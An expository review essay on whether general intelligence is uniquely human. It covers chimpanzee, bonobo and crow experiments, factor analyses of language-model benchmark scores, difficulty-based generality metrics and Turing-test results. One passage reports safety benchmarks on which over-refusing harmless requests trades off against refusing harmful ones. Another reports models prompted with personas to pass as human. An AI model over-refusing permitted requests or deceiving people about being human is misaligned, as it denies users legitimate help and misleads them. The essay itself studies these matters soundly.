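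Every chimpanzee that learned had watched it at least nine times. Rachel learned after nine observations and then worked the machine 926 times, but Renate never learned despite watching 406 times. Across both groups, chimpanzees that had watched more tended to learn sooner. The researchers estimated that an average female who had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one who had seen none.

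However, chimpanzees counted as watching if they were within a metre and a half when another chimpanzee succeeded, so those that spent the most time near the machine would also have watched the most. For this phase, the researchers had also moved the machines to the edge of the enclosure and were handing out the peanuts themselves. A third group with the same arrangement but no trained chimpanzee would show whether these changes helped. Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees learned from one another, but leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned which objects mattered.

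Chimpanzees don't always benefit from a demonstration. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that none of four chimpanzees learned to make and use the tools under any of six kinds of demonstration.

In both 2024 experiments, people worked out the solution and taught it to the demonstrators. The bees and chimpanzees passed it on but didn't improve on it. Human culture grows through both steps, and some researchers had thought animals lacked the first.

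### Changing beliefs and combining calls

Two results from 2025 concern abilities that many philosophers and linguists had thought only people have. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues hid food in one of two boxes, gave chimpanzees a clue about which box held it, and let them choose. They then gave the chimpanzees a clue pointing to the other box. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the new clue was stronger, for example when they saw the food instead of hearing something rattle. They also took account of evidence that an earlier clue was worthless, such as finding that the rattling came from a stone.

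An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch too, so the experimenters varied the order of strong and weak clues. The chimpanzees were less likely to switch if the weak clue came last. They could still have learned long ago that seeing food is a better sign than hearing it. Such learning is a harder way to explain the case of the worthless clue, because the chimpanzees had to connect a fact about the clue with a choice they had already made. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* cites related findings that apes and parrots can work out that food must be in one place because it isn't in the other.

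Mélissa Berthet and colleagues recorded about 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos and noted some 300 details of the circumstances for each one. They used these details to estimate what each call meant, then compared the meaning of each combination with the meanings of its parts. In three combinations, one call seemed to modify the other, much as "bad" in "bad dancer" describes how someone dances rather than what they are like as a person.

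One worry is that the meanings come from the researchers' notes and not from the bonobos' reactions. Playing new combinations to bonobos and seeing how they respond would be a better test. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues have done this with small birds called Japanese tits, and Reboul and colleagues cite a review that found the results compelling. Reboul and colleagues also say that no field study of animals has found productivity, which is the ability to apply a rule of combination to any number of new cases, and their own baboons failed to show it. People have this ability, so those who understand "brown cow" also understand "blue shirt".

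### Whether separate abilities add up

Even if crows can nest symbols, New Caledonian crows can choose a tool for a later task, and chimpanzees can weigh evidence, it doesn't yet follow that nothing is uniquely human and that Darwin was right. These abilities come from different species, and no animal has shown all of them, partly because hardly anyone has looked for all of them in the same animal.

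Small differences in each ability can also produce a large difference in what an animal achieves. Suppose a task requires ten abilities to work at once. If each works 90% of the time, the animal will succeed in 35% of its attempts, since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. If each works 60% of the time, it will succeed in only 0.6%, or about once in 165 attempts, and would probably give up before it learned anything. An observer would see a difference in kind, although each ability differs only in degree. Darwin could therefore be right about the components and Penn and colleagues right about the result. They themselves describe the gap as a difference in the degree to which minds approximate a system of symbols.

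But this calculation assumes that both animals can use all ten abilities together, and the experiments give reason to doubt that. The baboons that had learned "same" for objects took thousands of trials to apply it to foods. Sarah counted changes regardless of what had changed. These failures are better evidence for a difference in kind than any list of things that animals can't do, because general intelligence in the learning sense depends on applying what one has learned to new situations. But there are few such failures, and most come from laboratory animals that learned late in life and only to get food.

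Another explanation for why the gap looks so sharp, given by Thomas Suddendorf in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), is that all our closest relatives have died out. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, there would probably be minds at many points between a chimpanzee's and ours. There could still be a difference in kind. Bats can fly and shrews can't, even though bats must have evolved through ancestors that flew badly or only glided. Suddendorf also thinks it is too early to trace the whole gap to a single trait.

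Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the gap between people and animals comes from external systems of symbols, such as written words and numerals. If so, experiments that compare animals with educated adults are comparing them with people who have had a lot of help from these systems. The Tsimane' adults produced nested sequences, which suggests that reading and formal mathematics aren't necessary for that task, but these adults do have spoken language. Experiments can't easily take spoken language away from people, and only a few apes have had anything like it.

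A more direct test would use one animal and two abilities. For example, a crow could learn to nest symbols and, separately, to match pairs by whether their items are the same or different. It would then see nested sequences whose partners share only that relation, such as AA with BB and CD with EF. If the crow combined the two skills within a few trials, that would be good evidence for a difference of degree. If crows that were expert at both skills still had to learn the combination from scratch, and young children did not, Penn and colleagues would have much stronger evidence than they have now.

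## Correlations between benchmark scores in AI models

Few crows or chimpanzees have taken more than a handful of tests, but developers run most new language models on many benchmarks and publish the scores. Researchers can therefore look for a positive manifold in software by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then computing the correlations and the first factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. The calculation needs only a table of scores, so it works on language models as it did on Shalizi's cars.

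### The rise and fall of the first component

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Many scores are missing because the older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks, and developers stopped reporting the older benchmarks for newer models. Krakauer says 42% of the table's cells are full, but his count of 246 scores in 546 cells is 45%.

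Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores, as it would if every pair of benchmarks correlated at about 0.88. The average correlation between Spearman's school measures was 0.61.

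Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write out many steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second ability was emerging, with some models better at long searches for a solution and others better at recall.

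But the 64% comes from only four models, and as with the pigeons, chance inflates the first component in such a small sample. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average with four models. So the 64% can't show whether the general factor weakened, and Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

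Krakauer's comparison of the two middle periods is better evidence. Each period has seven models and all five benchmarks, and the first component fell from 92% to 77% between them. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, for example by training models to write code. He rules out the general improvement of models over time as an explanation, because the models within each period came out only months apart.

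That is more convincing for the second period, which lasted six months, than for the first, which lasted thirteen. Across the whole table, scores on MATH rose by about 34 percentage points a year, so models from opposite ends of the first period could differ a lot just because one was newer. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, real differences between models shrink and chance differences matter more, which weakens correlations even if nobody specialises.

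A smaller first component also wouldn't mean that models had become less general. If every model did every task perfectly, the scores would not vary and there would be no general factor. Krakauer concludes that AI is heading towards more varied kinds of ability rather than towards AGI. But the models' average scores rose, so his data don't rule out that individual models became more general in the breadth sense while the factor shrank.

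Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores, after which seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that a model gains one ability partly at the expense of another, which would support Gopnik's view that abilities conflict.

However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. With K benchmarks, the average correlation between the remainders is about −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found. The individual correlations may still mean something. MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated, at 0.59, and so did GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. But the second component was no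 larger than Krakauer would have expected from randomly shuffled scores.

### A single score for every model

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It gives these correlations as its reason for combining benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

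Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they choose the values that best fit this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so for a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts scores of 23% and 88%. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as capability, it can compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

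The published index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and its scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The method assumes a single dimension of capability rather than testing for one. Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity. The evidence is how well that number fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

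Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* jokingly uses "Claudiness" for the pattern that remains after accounting for general capability. These differences suggest that developers prioritize different skills, but the differences are small compared with the variation in general capability.

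In addition to benchmark scores, the index predicts models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take to do them. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. But Epoch AI warns that such correlations tend to be high when the data cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

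### One factor or several

Krakauer's sample is small, but larger samples also have a strong first factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 the paper describes as typical of people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance.

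Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so researchers can ask it far more questions, and longer tests give more consistent scores. When Ilić and Gignac used only the tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also less varied than a typical human battery, since nine of the 12 were parts of MMLU and none involved spatial reasoning. The three tests of specialist knowledge were practically the same test, with correlations of 0.98 or more.

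Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean knowledge and skill that a model acquired in training. Krakauer overstates their position when he says they decided on achievement. They say that intelligence tests need novel problems, and that correlations between scores on existing benchmarks can't show which of the two the factor reflects.

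*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a factor that explained 95% of the variance among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This battery from one specialised field produced a stronger factor than Krakauer's mixture of science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The size of a factor is therefore weak evidence of how general it is, as with the pheasants that learned only colour problems.

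Other analyses find several abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. Kearns thought this factor mostly measured the models' size. He built a statistical model that took size into account, and its three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The first seemed to involve simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and recognizing sarcasm, and the third keeping track of several steps.

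Kearns's results don't establish his conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. He had also rescaled the scores to correct for how they flatten out near the bottom and top of a test. Rescaling without any information about size split the factor almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So whether a researcher finds one big factor or two can depend on the scale used for the scores.

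*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four abilities and finds that mathematics depends more on the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning depends more on model size. Because different causes affect the two abilities, this is a better reason to separate them than a difference in factor weights.

The clearest exception to the positive manifold comes from safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight benchmarks and needs three factors, since one explains only 47% of the variance. Scores on two benchmarks that reward a model for refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89, but both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless requests that look harmful. These scores reflect how cautious developers make their models as well as what the models can do, so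 they don't count strongly against a general ability. But they show that benchmark scores don't have to rise together, and that this kind of analysis can detect a trade-off.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test batteries that are too narrow. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human abilities, but nobody has done the same for language models, which may need a different range of tests.

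### Why scores would rise together anyway

Even if every study found a single factor, that factor could come from how people make models. The most obvious cause is release date, which Krakauer found accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. If these two benchmarks had nothing in common except that later models do better, their scores would still correlate at √0.47 × √0.72, or 0.58. If every pair among five benchmarks correlated at 0.58, the first component would explain 66% of the variance, even with no shared ability.

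Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The trend therefore explains only part of the factor.

Models released on the same date can still differ greatly in size, as when Anthropic announced Claude 3 in three sizes at once. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and most of the improvement came below about ten billion parameters. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation among his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average Ilić and Gignac give for people.

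Training data can have the same effect. Most developers use text from the internet, which covers mathematics, history, programming and many other subjects. A developer that collects more of this text gets more examples of each subject, so the model improves in all of them even if learning one doesn't help with another. This is close to Thomson's explanation of g, with pieces of text in place of his bonds.

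Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at. A company with plenty of money can prepare its model for all of them, while a small company may not be able to prepare for any. Scores on different benchmarks would then correlate partly because companies have different budgets.

But uneven preparation can also hide a common ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed more closely when every model had practised on each benchmark before being ranked on it. The rankings agreed less before practice partly because some models were more familiar with one kind of question. Since both benchmarks test mathematics, though, this is evidence of a shared mathematical skill and not of general intelligence.

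Finally, models are not independent cases in the way unrelated people are. Many on public leaderboards are modified versions or mixtures of other models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and excluded 85% as too similar, which left 591. Their strictest filter compared models' names and numbers of parameters, so it could have kept two near-copies with very different names. The results hardly changed with looser filters. But if most of the 591 models descended from, say, 20 originals, the correlations would be much less certain than the sample size suggests.

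Even if the factor remained after we removed all these influences, it would describe only differences between models. As with the pocket calculators, it would not show that any of them could learn something new. Language models differ from calculators in that a single network does all the tasks, and its parts may well serve several of them, but the correlations alone don't show how much the tasks rely on the same parts.

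Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should drop the assumption of an underlying intelligence and instead measure how widely a model succeeds. That would show how broad the model's abilities are but not explain why it succeeds, which matters for predicting how it will do on a new kind of task.

### Models of the same date and size

A better analysis would compare models that share a release date, a size and an amount of training data. Krakauer controlled for release date but not size, and Kearns controlled for size but not release date. If the correlations disappeared among such closely matched models, the factor would measure little more than how much each developer had spent. If the correlations stayed near 0.5, something else would have to explain them, such as better training methods or an ability that many tasks use.

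An experiment could go further, because researchers can control all of a model's training, which they can't do with people. They could train 40 small models of the same size on the same amount of text, but vary the split between mathematics and history. If the two skills were separate, models that did well at one should do worse at the other. If learning mathematics also improved a general ability, history scores should fall less than the loss of history text would predict, or even rise. Matzel's group did a similar experiment when they trained the working memory of mice and looked for improvement on other tasks.

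Another useful test is whether the factors predict success on tasks that the analysis left out. Kearns did this with each of his 19 sets of questions in turn. He estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the weaker models to work out how those abilities related to the missing set, and then predicted the strongest models' scores on it. His average error was about a third of the error from predicting with size alone. The models' scores on some sets therefore contain information about their scores on others that their size does not. But all 19 sets come from the same benchmark and share much of its format, so a harder test would be to predict scores on a kind of task invented after the models were trained.

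## Measuring one agent's generality by task difficulty

A factor computed from the scores of many mice or many models can't show how general any one of them is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that needs only one agent's results and a difficulty for each task. By this measure, an agent is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. This makes it possible to test whether animals are general but less intelligent.

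### Capability, spread and generality

Let h be a level of difficulty, starting at 0, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at that level that the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. The next quantity, M, weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks, and it then equals Ψ²/2. The spread, S, measures how far the agent is from that pattern, and generality is 1/S:

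S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to 4, half of the tasks from 4 to 6 and none above 6. Its capability is 4 + ½ × 2, or 5. The tasks up to 4 contribute 8 to M and those from 4 to 6 contribute 5, so M is 13. S is then √(26 − 25), or 1, and its generality is 1. Agent B solves half of the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so S is √(50 − 25), or 5, and its generality is 0.2.

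To see why A is more general, suppose that there are many kinds of task, and that in each kind an agent always succeeds below some limit of difficulty and always fails above it. Capability is then the average of these limits, and spread is their standard deviation. Agent A's results would fit a limit of 4 in half of the kinds and 6 in the other half. Agent B's would fit an agent that can do every task in half of the kinds and none in the other half. We can therefore predict fairly well whether A will solve a task from its difficulty alone, but for B we also need to know what kind of task it is.

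Agent B could also know nothing and be guessing, which produces the same flat curve if every task has two possible answers. Giving B each task several times would distinguish a specialist from a guesser, because only a specialist would keep solving the same tasks.

Doubling every difficulty value halves an agent's generality, because spread has the same units as difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use a normalised version of generality to compare different tests, which is 1 for an agent with no spread, 0 for one with a flat curve and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks. Agent A scores just under 1 and agent B scores 0.

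They also use the measure to explain why generality might evolve. If all tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, and hard ones need more brain tissue and energy, an animal gets the most from its brain by covering the easy tasks first. But this explanation depends on tasks being equally common and rewarding. A honeybee has to build comb far more often than it faces most other problems, so it may benefit more from being good at that one task, even if the skill takes a lot of brain tissue and energy.

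### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to data on people, other animals and software. The table gives the average normalised generality in each data set and its correlation with capability.

| Task | Subjects | What set the difficulty | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
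| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Shortest program that produces the series, and its running time | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising objects | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the picture | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | How many similar flowers belong to other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises | The same programs | Number of steps in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
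| 45 video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Ranks among the players | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | Ranks among the orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Physical and social problems | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Scores of a reference group | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Capability and generality diverged in most of these data sets. The clearest example is the letter series, in which the task is to complete a sequence such as a, c, e, g. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series of that type but failed simple ones with a different pattern. MagicHaskeller, a program not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both measures.

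Object recognition was the exception. The subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques always got more than 60% of the easiest pictures right, but none of the networks did. However, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the correlation of 0.92 may come from the narrow range of difficulties and from pooling the answers of 1,472 people.

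They conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But in one comparison they report, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

Spearman proposed that g is stronger among less able people, which psychologists call the law of diminishing returns. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking whether generality falls as capability rises. Generality clearly fell only for the irises, and only on one of the two difficulty scales. Spearman's law is about how strongly tests correlate within a group, so this result doesn't refute it. Some of the near-zero correlations between capability and generality may also reflect noise. Each person attempted only 23 mazes, so a few careless mistakes could change their measured generality a lot.

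A more serious limitation is that most of the data sets contain only one kind of task. Someone perfectly general at mazes can solve every maze up to some difficulty, but Deep Blue might meet the same standard on chess problems. These results therefore show how consistent the subjects were within a narrow field, but provide little evidence about generality across fields.

The video games and the primate tasks are more varied, but their difficulty was defined by the scores. Passing a difficult version of a game meant beating a large share of the other players on it. An agent that beats 90% of the players has also beaten 50% of them, so it can never pass the hard version of a game and fail the easy one. Normalised generality therefore can't fall below 0 for any agent, so the 0.83 for video games isn't comparable with the 0.31 for mazes. Ranking also makes the measure depend on a population again,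 which it was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing a difficulty scale

The rats had to tell a new odour from up to 72 they had already smelled, and most did almost as well with many odours as with few. This gives a nearly flat curve and low normalised generality, although a rat that was right 95% of the time at every level would be very good at the task. The number of odours probably isn't what makes the task hard for a rat. A low score can therefore result from either the agent's abilities or the choice of difficulty scale, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

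With the irises, changing the scale also changed which programs scored highest. On the first scale, a neural network had the highest capability and a type of decision tree had the highest generality. On the second, two other kinds of program ranked highest on these two measures.

Changing the difficulty scale can change which agent is more capable, even if the tasks stay in the same order. Suppose one agent has a limit of 5 in every kind of task, while another has a limit of 2 in half of the kinds and 9 in the rest. Their capabilities are 5 and 5.5, so the second is more capable. If we replace every difficulty with its square root, which keeps the tasks in the same order, the capabilities become 2.24 and 2.21, so the first agent is more capable.

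The problem is worse when tasks that are hard for people are easy for software. A program that solves every task above 5 on a scale of human difficulty from 0 to 10, and none below, has a generality of 0.14, the lowest possible for its capability. If we order the same tasks by how hard they are for the program, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. A person with the opposite strengths would look perfectly general on the human scale and as narrow as possible on the program's scale.

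The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust a program with a job needs to know if it will fail at things people find easy, so a human scale is useful. But a human scale can't fairly settle whether people are more general than software, because it favours people.

Tasks that are hard for people are often hard for machines too, but not always. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles where all three judgments were correct and 18% of those where all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles where all three were wrong.

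Language models also seem to encode how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, examined the internal activity of 60 models as they processed mathematics and programming problems. A simple formula applied to this activity predicted human difficulty ratings, with a correlation of about 0.88 for one set of competition problems. It was much worse at predicting difficulty as measured by models' own performance.

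In other cases, a task's difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict its difficulty for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on language models that grade schoolchildren's short answers. The questions on which human graders disagreed weren't reliably the ones that models had trouble grading. Human graders disagree when an answer or a marking rule is ambiguous, while models often have trouble with children's spelling.

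A difficulty scale based on neither people nor current software would favor neither. The letter series come closest, since their difficulty depends on the length and running time of a program. People did better on the series rated easier on this scale, so the scale isn't arbitrary. But program length depends on the programming language, as it does in the Legg–Hutter measure, and nobody knows how to calculate program length for comforting a friend or climbing a tree.

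### Rating tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues including Hernández-Orallo (2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026), replaced the single difficulty scale with 18 demand scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person. The language model GPT-4o used written descriptions of the levels to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5.

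To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that demand logical reasoning at least as much as any other ability. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit a smooth curve and take the area under it as the model's ability. This area is what the 2021 proposal calls capability, calculated separately for each scale. A model with an ability of 4 should solve about half of the questions at level 4.

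Adding harder questions to a benchmark lowers a model's average score but should leave its ability unchanged. In the 2025 version's example, Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of 3,785 questions right and had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would reduce its average to below 40% but would not change the curve or its ability of 4.3.

The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. GSM8K and OlymMATH are both meant to test mathematical reasoning, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 90.5% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Typical GSM8K questions need reasoning at levels 0 to 2, while typical hard OlymMATH questions need level 4 or 5. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, so both scores are roughly as expected.

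Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. For each model, they trained a statistical program on the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They measured the program's accuracy as the probability that it would rank a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, where random ranking would give 0.5. This probability averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text reached 0.79 for new tasks.

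If a model's success came only from skills tied to particular benchmarks, ratings of general demands should be of little use in predicting how it will do on a new one. The 0.75 is therefore some evidence that many tasks draw on the same abilities. But part of the accuracy comes from the ratings for length, unusualness and guessing, which don't measure ability in the ordinary sense. Unusual questions may be hard for a model only because it has seen few like them, as we would expect if it had a large store of narrow skills. The new benchmarks also consisted entirely of written questions with definite answers.

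Good predictions also don't show that minds consist of these 18 abilities. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, says the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well the list predicts results.

The levels are based on how many people can solve a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to solve a question at level l, so about one in a thousand should be able to solve one at level 4. But most five-year-olds can pass the Sally–Anne test, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five members of the team, which shows that it applied the level descriptions as they intended, but not that the levels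 match what people can do.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by estimating the share p of the world's population that would answer each question correctly. The question's level is −log_B(p), so if the base B is 10, a question that 1% of people would answer correctly is at level 2. Most human test results come from particular groups, such as schoolchildren in certain countries. Romero and colleagues therefore described each group to a language model, gave it the group's success rate and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world.

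This method uses language models to set the scale for measuring language models, but these models may misjudge how hard tasks are for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty estimates agreed more with each other than with students' results, and that advanced models overestimated what students could do. Romero and colleagues checked their method on groups whose results they knew and report small errors. But no test has sampled the whole world, so nobody can directly check the final step.

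A scale based on the share of people who succeed also has an upper limit. With a base of 10, a question that only one living person could answer would be just below level 10, and the scale can't rank questions that nobody can answer. The existing questions are all well below level 10, and very few reach level 5. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20. This assumption matters most for the strongest models, which still succeed at the highest levels tested.

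Researchers have also used the ratings for other purposes, such as choosing small sets of questions to replace whole benchmarks in *Scales++* (2025). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a demand as something a fully competent solver must have to answer correctly. But solvers can reach the same answer in different ways. A person may need to work out what Sally believes, while a model may recognise a familiar puzzle. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a model that passes such tests by matching patterns may fail in a new situation. The scales can account for this only to the extent that their unusualness rating captures what the model has seen before.

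### Average success and learning

In their case for measuring generality instead of intelligence, Dhar and colleagues borrow the idea of a difficulty curve from the 2021 paper. They argue, correctly, that average success isn't enough, because one agent may fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest ones. But they also define generality as average success. Their formula for spread, which they attribute to the 2021 paper, is different too:

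S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. The formula measures how close these tasks are to each other in difficulty, not whether they include the easiest ones. The table compares the three definitions for agents A and B and three others, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | 2021 generality | Dhar and colleagues' 1/S | Average success |
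| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything up to 5 | Infinite | 0.31 | 50% |
| Agent A | 1 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Only tasks above 5 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 50% |
| Everything up to 10 | Infinite | 0.11 | 100% |

Under the new formula, an agent that fails every easy task and solves every hard one ties for the highest generality, while an agent that solves everything gets the lowest. The original formula avoids both results, so it is the better choice for measuring generality by difficulty.

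Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing a model on n tasks instead of one makes the estimate of its average success about √n times more accurate. The last step of their proof leaves out part of the error. Even with a million questions on each of ten kinds of task, researchers would have tested only ten kinds, and the model might do much better or worse on an eleventh. Adding more kinds of task would therefore improve the estimate more than adding questions of the same kinds.

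Everything so far concerns what an agent can do when tested, the breadth sense of general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think their measure could also apply to learning. The difficulty of a learning task would then depend on how much practice and help the agent gets, and on which skills it needs beforehand. For example, an animal has to recognise food before it can learn where to find it. Researchers would therefore need to map which skills depend on which others. Otherwise, they could mistake the lack of a single earlier skill for a general inability to learn.

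## Scoring software against the range of human abilities

The scales in the last section use people mainly to decide how hard a task is. Other researchers compare software with people directly. They either ask judges to tell the two apart or work through a list of human abilities and count how many a program has.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Since a judge can bring up almost any subject, Turing thought a machine would need a wide range of abilities to pass.

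Language models first did well in an easier version of the Turing test, in which each judge talks to only one partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges who talked to a partner for five minutes took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

Jones and Bergen then ran Turing's version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first releasing the results in March 2025. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as judge and as human partner. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models were told only to convince the judge that they were human. Others also got the persona of an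 introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human.

| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
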